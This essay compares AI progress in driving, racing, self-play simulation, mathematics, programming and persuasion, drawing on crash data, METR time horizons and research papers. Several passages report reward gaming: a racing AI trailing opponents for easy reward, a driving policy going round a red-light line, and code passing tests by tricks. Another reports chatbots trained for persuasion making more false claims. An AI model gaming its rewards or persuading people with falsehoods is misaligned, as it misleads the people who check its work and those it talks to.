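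On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order will stand until Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, but kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. Sataua reports that the company still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

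On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first is for the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The second is for intersections where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

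Waymo's cars have had similar difficulty with school buses. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing such buses, but most of the known violations happened after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

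The freeway incidents are hard to compare with the crash figures. They caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in the crash counts, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway. At the earlier pace of 16 million miles a month, Waymo would have driven around 21 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, so the 11 incidents work out to about one every 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but Waymo has not published how many of its miles were on freeways. No one counts how often human drivers enter closed lanes, either. But most people probably never drive past a police roadblock, which suggests that Waymo can have far fewer crashes than average and still be worse than most people in some unusual situations.

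### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles but growing quickly. It began its taxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee supervising in each. By November 2026 it offered unsupervised rides in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida. Fort Worth was the seventh, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

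Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to over 1 million by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether this total includes supervised rides or testing. A website that relies partly on volunteers' sightings put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

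Even 10 million driverless miles would be too few to reveal much about the death rate. With no deaths so far, the upper bound would be 30 per 100 million miles, nearly 28 times the average human rate. Injury crashes could be compared sooner, because human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 38 in that distance, but only if we knew how many of the miles had no supervisor. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues from federal reports that crashes of Tesla's taxis have grown faster than their miles. Motorhead is a persistent critic of the company, and the claim is hard to check without a reliable count of driverless miles. For now there is no good evidence that Tesla's driverless taxis are better or worse than the average driver.

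### How fast is driving improving?

Crash rates compare self-driving cars with human drivers at one point in time. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the speed of improvement. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares driving with software, mathematics and other skills on a single scale, the **time horizon**. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

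For driving, METR used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system for private cars that a person must supervise. METR counted a drive of a given duration as a success if the car completed it without a **disengagement**, which means the person taking over. METR took its data from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners and two tracking apps. It gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

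Suppose a version of the software has one disengagement per 100 miles on both city roads and highways. A hundred city miles take 200 minutes and a hundred highway miles take 100, so the car has two disengagements in 300 minutes, or one every 150 minutes on average. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the probability of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/150). This falls to one half at t = 150 × ln 2 ≈ 104 minutes, which is the time horizon.

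METR found that Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months. The horizons for software, mathematics competitions and science questions doubled every two to six months. Over two years, doubling every 20 months multiplies a horizon by 2.3, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. METR saw no sign that the exponential improvement in driving was levelling off.

The result is only a rough guide to driving in general. Tesla owners choose when to switch the system on, and they may use it mainly on roads they know it can handle. If they try harder roads as the software gets better, the data will understate its progress. People also take over because they are impatient or nervous, so a disengagement does not always mean the car made a mistake. The calculation assumes constant risk, but disengagements probably cluster in difficult places such as roadworks.

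A larger problem is that METR had no usable figures for Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions as early as 2017, but METR could not tell what counted as an intervention. The time horizon depends heavily on the definition of failure. If failure meant an injury crash, Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles would correspond to a time horizon of about 34,000 hours at 30 miles an hour, or nearly four years of continuous driving.

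It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to driving itself. Driving was the only skill for which METR used real-world records. Its data on the other skills came from benchmarks, whose tasks are cheap to run and score. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, and suspects that researchers may tend to create them for skills that are about to improve quickly. Progress in real programming work might therefore have been slower than on the benchmarks, and closer to the pace of progress in driving.

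## Why has driving been slower than games and racing?

In simulated traffic, machines can learn to drive about as quickly as they learn board games. In 2025 researchers at Apple took under ten days to train a policy from scratch to drive through simulated cities, and it beat the best earlier systems on three standard tests. Progress on real roads must therefore have been slowed by something that the simulation left out or made easier. The main possible causes are other road users, the need to satisfy several objectives at once, the lack of an exact simulator, rare events, the reliability that people demand on public roads, and regulation and cost. Car racing helps to separate these causes because it requires the same basic skill under much easier conditions.

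### Racing against the clock and against people

GT Sophy, a program from Sony AI, races cars in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained it inside the game, which runs only in real time. To collect experience faster, they used 10 to 20 consoles, each with up to 20 cars practising at once. Ten consoles with 20 cars each collect 4,800 hours of driving a day.

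GT Sophy could get around a track after a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the players on a public ranking site. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain the last few tenths of a second. On the track where people came closest to its times, all 15 training runs reached superhuman speed, most in about 10 days and the slowest in 25. In July 2021 three top drivers each tried to beat its time on a different track, and GT Sophy won by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

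At the same event, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. The program could set superhuman lap times but was not yet superhuman at racing. Wurman and colleagues then changed its training, practice opponents and network size, and it won the October rematch by 104 points to 52. A training run with other cars took 7 to 12 days, while the improvements took nearly four months.

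Part of the difficulty was specifying the objective. GT Sophy's basic reward was for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and skidding. If a fast opponent was ahead, the program learned to follow it, which earned the progress reward without risking a crash, so the designers added a reward for gaining ground on other cars.

Wurman and colleagues also had to teach GT Sophy to avoid fouls. In a race, human stewards decide whether a collision was a foul, and their rules are ambiguous. The game records that two cars touched, but not who was to blame. The researchers tried to calculate blame from the situation, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. So in training they penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for hitting a car from behind and for other contact that stewards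 would probably punish. Even so, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race of the rematch.

GT Sophy had advantages that no road car has. The game supplied the exact position, speed and acceleration of every nearby car. The program also practised in the same game it raced in, so its skills did not have to transfer from a simulation to the real world. When it crashed, it lost only points.

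### Other road users

Self-play alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race people. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and a program that has raced only copies of itself will then hit the car ahead. A driver can be penalised because of an opponent's mistake, whereas in Go an opponent's mistake can only help. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has mostly succeeded in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which is probably not true of driving. Wurman and colleagues solved the problem for GT Sophy by adding other opponents to its training, including the game's slower built-in drivers.

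In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training in 64,000 simulated four-drone races to measure how much the choice of opponents matters. Policies trained alone, purely for speed, had the best average lap time, at 4.93 seconds. But when four copies of one such policy raced each other, all took the same line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

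The most reliable policies trained in a league, where three-quarters of their opponents were their own past versions and the rest came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including reckless ones trained only for speed. Their average lap took 4.96 seconds, 0.03 seconds longer. Across races with different numbers of drones, 23% of the league-trained drones crashed, compared with 78% of those trained alone. The speed-only policies still won the most races, so they would be the better choice if only first place counted.

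Skill learned alongside some agents does not always carry over to racing against others. When Geles and colleagues trained four drone policies together, the policies learned complementary racing lines and almost never collided. When each policy raced copies of itself instead, the drones completed only about 60% of the distance on average.

The league-trained policy also worked on real drones, though the samples are small. In five races against Marvin Schaepper, one of the champions who had raced Swift, the drone finished every time, while Schaepper covered 53% of the distance on average before crashing. When three drones raced against him, they averaged 92% of the distance and he averaged 58%.

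Training took 27 hours on one GPU, about 30 times as long as Swift's first 50 minutes but still only about a day. Other agents therefore make a naive policy useless, but they don't make a good one slow to train. This may not hold for roads, because the drones had at most seven rivals, all flying the same course, while drivers meet cyclists, children and lorries that are all going to different places. Even on that shared course, completion fell to 56% with eight drones. External cameras also tracked every drone, so none had to find the others by itself.

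### Ten days of simulated traffic

Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, covers much more of that variety. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy trained in Gigaflow to control every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each agent gets a random mix of priorities, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. When controlling one agent, the policy has no information about the others' priorities, so it has to learn to deal with unpredictable drivers.

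A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight GPUs. That is nearly four times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by June 2026. At Apple's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

The policy's skills appeared one after another. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge into one. After a billion practice steps, which take about 14 minutes, the cars drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or about a day, every car got through.

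Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it beat systems that specialised in each. One benchmark, Waymax, uses short scenes that Waymo recorded in real traffic. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. After reviewing them all, the researchers judged that the policy had caused only five that it could have avoided. Most of the others happened because the benchmark's own cars swerved into it or because the scene began with two objects already touching.

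In a longer simulation, the policy drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents. This is not comparable to the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because every other car in the simulation followed the same policy at its most cautious settings, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances.

*TerraZero* (2026), which presents a newer driving simulator, criticises Gigaflow for training only on synthetic maps. This seems a minor flaw, because the policy also did well on maps of real cities. A more serious limit, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested the policy only in simulation and largely left out perception. Gigaflow is strong evidence that a machine can quickly learn what to do in traffic when it is given the location of everything around it.

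Reproducing the result has been difficult. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On the main test of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Scale may explain much of the difference, because they used much smaller networks and a single GPU, and the policy they studied more closely had 57 years of practice instead of Gigaflow's 9,500.

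### Safety, progress, law and comfort

A Go program has one objective, but a driver has to arrive, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep passengers comfortable. Self-play systems usually combine these into a weighted sum,

R = c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + cₙRₙ,

where each R is a reward or penalty and each c sets its importance. In the Tartu simulator, reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, and running a red light costs between 0 and 1. A driver whose penalty is 0.1 gains 0.15 points if running the light lets it reach one more waypoint.

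Even with the red-light penalty at its maximum, the Tartu policy sometimes avoided it by driving around the red light. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car moved into the oncoming lane and passed the end of the line. Most of the remaining violations arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently.

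The policy also developed its own driving conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that should have given way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the line that marks where to yield, the outcome changed in only one case. The reward had not encouraged the cars to respect these lines, and the researchers have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded, although a driving examiner can usually tell at a glance.

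Such habits can work well among copies of the same policy and still be dangerous around people. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Researchers disagree about how much work it takes to correct. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe Gigaflow's reward as minimal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine separately tuned terms in it and consider such tuning brittle and laborious. The two papers share an author, Eugene Vinitsky.

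Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To this they added 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first trained a policy τ to imitate the recordings, then trained the real policy π by self-play with a penalty for departing from τ:

penalty = λ · Σ τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a, and λ sets the strength. Suppose that τ waits at a narrow gap with a probability of 90% and goes with a probability of 10%. If π is equally likely to do either, the sum is 0.37. If π waits 80% of the time, the sum is only 0.04. The policy can therefore depart slightly from human habits at little cost, but larger departures have to earn much more reward.

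In tests among replays of real human drivers, the 30 minutes of data reduced the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. So although having several objectives complicates the design of a policy, many of the conventions seem teachable with little data and compute. The policy is still far from safe. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds, so 0.7% means, on average, at least one at-fault collision every 21 minutes. The test is harsher than real traffic because the replayed drivers cannot react, but no plausible correction for this would make the rate acceptable.

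### Cameras and simulators

Domain randomisation solves part of the simulation problem, as it does in drone racing. At first, the Tartu policies made no real progress in CARLA, because its cars responded to steering and acceleration differently from those in training. Sisask and colleagues overcame this by randomly varying both responses by up to 10% during training. Ordinary driving is also probably easier to model than flying a drone at the limit of its thrust.

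A real car has to work out from its sensors where other vehicles are, but a simulator that produces realistic camera images runs much more slowly than one that produces a list of positions. As a compromise, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses images in which cars and pedestrians appear as plain boxes. Its simulator runs about 50,000 steps a second on one GPU, roughly a third of Gigaflow's speed per GPU.

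Reinforcement learning directly from these images took too much computation, because every step requires running a large network. Rowe and colleagues therefore first trained a small policy on exact positions. A larger network then drove all the cars using the images and learned to copy what the small policy would have done. Finally, they adapted the network's image-processing layers to real camera data.

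The researchers had taught a machine to handle traffic when given exact positions, but performance was much worse once it had to rely on a camera. On a photorealistic benchmark, their best system completed half of each route on average and had a driving score of 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best rival, which learned from human driving. The benchmark includes deliberately extreme scenes, so the score is weak evidence of how well commercial cars with more sensors can see.

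### Rare events

Some skills are hard to learn because the chance to practise them rarely comes up. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem. In a slingshot pass, for example, a driver follows closely behind another car on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. This may happen only a few times in a race, or never. With help from a retired competitive player, the researchers listed the situations most likely to decide a race on each track and had GT Sophy practise variations of them throughout its training.

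An expert can list these situations for a track, but public roads have far more of them. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the most dangerous are so rare that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular one. The company, which develops driverless trucks, therefore uses self-play to practise them. Gigaflow also concentrates on unusual moments by discarding up to 80% of its practice data, mostly from ordinary driving in which the policy had little left to learn.

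Self-play can produce only the events that its simulator can represent. Gigaflow simulates vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop lines, and its cars will meet many strange combinations of these. But the cars have no input for an officer's hand signals, so no amount of practice would teach them to obey those signals. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic.

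Engineers can add a rare event to the simulator once they know about it, but they learn about such events slowly at first. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, and something that happens once in a million miles would have come up about ten times in that period. At the pace of early 2026, it would come up about 16 times a month.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy said each further nine takes about the same amount of work. Driving needs many nines because failures can injure people.

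A faultless demonstration ride is weak evidence that self-driving technology is nearly ready. A car that fails on average once every 100 miles has about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of completing a 10-mile trip without a fault. Karpathy had a faultless demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready.

Each added nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer, so the distance between them has to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10). Going from one failure in 10 miles to one in a million takes five nines, or about 17 doublings. METR found about 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's system, compared with about three a year for software tasks. Karpathy recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which is between 1.3 and 2 doublings a year.

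| Rate of improvement | Time per nine | From 1 failure in 10 miles to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 doublings a year (METR, Tesla) | 5.5 years | 28 years |
| 1.3 to 2 a year (Karpathy's recollection) | 1.7 to 2.5 years | 8 to 13 years |
| 3 a year (METR, software) | 1.1 years | 5.5 years |

Karpathy was unsure of the number of nines, and METR's figure relies on owners' reports, so Tesla's true rate could be anywhere in this range. But even at the pace of software, reaching five nines would take more than five years.

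Driving requires far more reliability than becoming a champion in games or racing. Swift lost ten of its 25 races and still beat all three of its human opponents overall. In the races with three drones against Schaepper, the drones of Geles and colleagues flew a combined mile and a half and had at least one collision. Waymo's cars drive about a million times as far for each injury crash. This comparison favors Waymo because most collisions injure no one, but it gives an idea of the difference in standards.

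It is less certain that every nine takes the same work. Suppose the most common kind of failure accounts for half of all failures, the next for a quarter and the next for an eighth. Fixing them in order halves the failure rate each time, so each nine takes three or four fixes. But if the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, n fixes leave 1/(n + 1) of the failures. The first nine takes 9 fixes, the second takes 90 more and the third another 900. Each nine then takes the same work only if developers can fix ten times as many problems at once as they did for the previous nine. Larger fleets and better learning methods may have made this possible, because METR saw no slowdown in Tesla's exponential trend.

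Patel objected that much of the early work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and newer general models already have some of both. A model that understands what a person waving at traffic means does not need separate training for every gesture. Karpathy only partly agreed, because these models still make many mistakes.

### Proof, permission and cost

It is also possible that cars could drive well enough years ago, and that companies have since been proving it, getting permission and reducing costs. Karpathy mentions law, insurance and public attitudes, and thinks Waymo has few cars mainly because they are not yet economical. Copying a Go program costs almost nothing, but each new driverless taxi needs a vehicle, sensors, and staff to maintain it and help it remotely.

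Comparing the systems narrows down the possible causes:

| Difficulty | GT Sophy | League-trained drones | Gigaflow | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between simulation and reality | No | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Must find other agents with its own sensors | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rare events that designers did not foresee | Few | Few | Few | Many |
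| Crashes must be extremely rare | No | No | No | Yes |
| Needs permission to use public roads | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training time | About 10 days | 27 hours | Under 10 days | No single run |

Other agents and multiple objectives cannot by themselves explain decades of delay, because systems that had to deal with both have trained in days. The other difficulties mostly occur together in the taxi, so the table cannot separate their effects.

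Waymo's history suggests that proving safety and getting permission were not the main obstacles before 2020. Its first ride without a driver on public roads, in 2015, showed that such rides were possible in at least some places. Waymo did not open them to the public until 2020, probably because it did not yet trust the cars enough. It did not have to prove statistically that the cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers, because it opened the service long before it had driven enough miles to show this.

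Cost and permission probably explain more of the delay since 2020, when the question became how many cars Waymo could run and where. But permission still depends partly on skill, since California will lift its freeway ban only when Waymo's cars can reliably handle roadworks and other hazards.

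## Do mathematics, programming and persuasion improve as fast as games?

In under four years, AI systems went from the level of an average contestant in programming competitions to outscoring the best human team. AI improved about as fast in mathematics. In both subjects, a computer can often check an answer in seconds and a wrong answer injures nobody, so they avoid two of the main difficulties of driving. Persuasion has no automatic check, because the only way to find out whether people changed their minds is to ask them. Even so, commercial chatbots are now more persuasive than human experts, at least in text.

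### How a language model learns from checked answers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In **pretraining**, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. After that it can attempt almost any question, though often badly. Developers can then improve it by reinforcement learning on any task with a **verifiable reward**, meaning a reward that a program can compute reliably. In mathematics, the program might compare the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs tests on the model's code.

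A common method is group relative policy optimisation, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each round has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to one problem. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the answers differ.
2. **Score.** A program gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. **Compare.** Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation).
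4. **Adjust.** Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to A. A limit keeps any single round from changing the model too much.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

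| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to penalise |

If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the group's average and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems it can sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will produce a mix of right and wrong answers in about 90% of groups of eight. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about one group in 125 will contain a right answer. Self-play avoids this because a copy of the program is always an even match. Here, developers have to find problems of suitable difficulty, much as the makers of the Generals.io program placed the two generals close together at first.

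Like Michie's matchboxes, the method also rewards mistakes made on the way to a success, because every token in a right answer gets the same credit, even those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. The reward depends only on what the program checks, so code that passes the tests by a trick gets the same reward as code that solves the problem.

Training in mathematics can be as short as it is for board games. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model for 198 hours, or about eight days, on 512 GPUs. Its score on the AIME, an American qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But unlike AlphaZero, which started from random moves, this model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Its pretraining took about 26 times as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning.

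### Programming contests

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first program to do about as well as an average contestant in programming contests. In *Competition-level code generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues entered it in simulations of ten contests on the website Codeforces, and on average it ranked in the top 54.3%. It relied partly on brute force, writing up to a million programs for each problem, discarding those that failed the example tests, and submitting at most ten of the rest.

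OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) places GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at the 11th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. OpenAI's o3, announced that December, reached the 99.8th percentile after much more reinforcement learning on problems with checked answers. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so this training may not account for the whole gain.

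At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems within the contest's time limit. The best human team solved eleven, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. OpenAI's models outperformed the best humans at only this one event, and the models were not limited to a single computer as each student team was. Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour contest in Tokyo run by the company AtCoder, and an OpenAI model came second. The problem had no perfect solution, so contestants competed to find the best approximate one.

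### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

The MATH benchmark, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives a rough measure of the human range in mathematics. The best language model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. A computer science student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024. Models therefore went from above the student's score to above the medallist's in a little over two years, though each human score comes from one person who tried 20 problems.

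The olympiad itself is much harder, because contestants must write full proofs. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the normal time. Several students scored full marks, so the models were not yet superhuman.

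When Epoch AI, a research group, released FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof was joint work by him and Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community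 certified it as correct the next day, which shows that a computer can verify a proof that no human could have written and no one will read in full.

| Test | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | Above one student, June 2022 | Above one olympiad medallist, September 2024 | 2¼ years |
| Programming contests | Average contestant, February 2022 | Above the best team at one event, September 2025 | About 3½ years |
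| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

These times are much shorter than the three to five decades that draughts, chess and Go took, and closer to the times for ImageNet and for AlphaGo's last two years. The comparison with Go is slightly unfair because an average Codeforces contestant is well above a beginner.

### Longer and longer tasks

Contest problems are short. To follow progress on longer work, METR, the nonprofit that also compared driving with other skills, uses the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it does this. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is

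P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. If b were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

The curve doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

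Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, now double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

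METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable, but its estimates of the horizons themselves seem less so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This could change the doubling time.

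Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This would have made earlier progress look too fast, but it cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already above 30 minutes.

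Whether the pace will last depends partly on how much reinforcement learning developers can still add. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the budget, a developer can do ten times as much of it by spending 9% more in total. If it uses half, doing ten times as much requires a total budget five and a half times as large. METR's November estimate is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

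METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Persuasion, which only people can score

AlphaZero could play 1,300 practice games of chess a second. A persuasion experiment needs a human listener for every conversation, and the result is noisy because people's answers vary for many reasons. Training a model directly on those results would be extremely slow.

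Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues worked around this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They collected tens of thousands of conversations in which a chatbot argued for a political position and people rated their agreement before and after. They used these conversations to train a **reward model**, a network that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot then wrote several replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Training methods like this made models up to 51% more persuasive.

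The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of false claims. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade by giving as much information as possible, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward was based on changes in people's opinions, and people rarely check claims during a conversation, so the reward did not favour true claims over false ones.

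Their next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared experts with commercial chatbots that were given written instructions but no special training. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a chatbot or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The effects below are in points on that scale, compared with a non-political chat.

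| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. As coaching, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's.

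So the chatbots are superhuman at this task. The human range is also narrow, with only 5 points between ordinary people and coached world-class debaters. The AI's lead over those debaters is nearly as large. A machine that has reached the level of ordinary people needs little further improvement to pass everyone. It is hard to say how long that improvement took, because few earlier systems were given the same test. IBM's Project Debater lost a public debate to the champion debater Harish Natarajan in 2019, but that debate consisted of spoken speeches.

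Much of the AI's lead comes from speed. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. The AI was more persuasive partly because it could write more in less time, which has little to do with choosing better arguments. Swift's faster reactions gave it a similar advantage.

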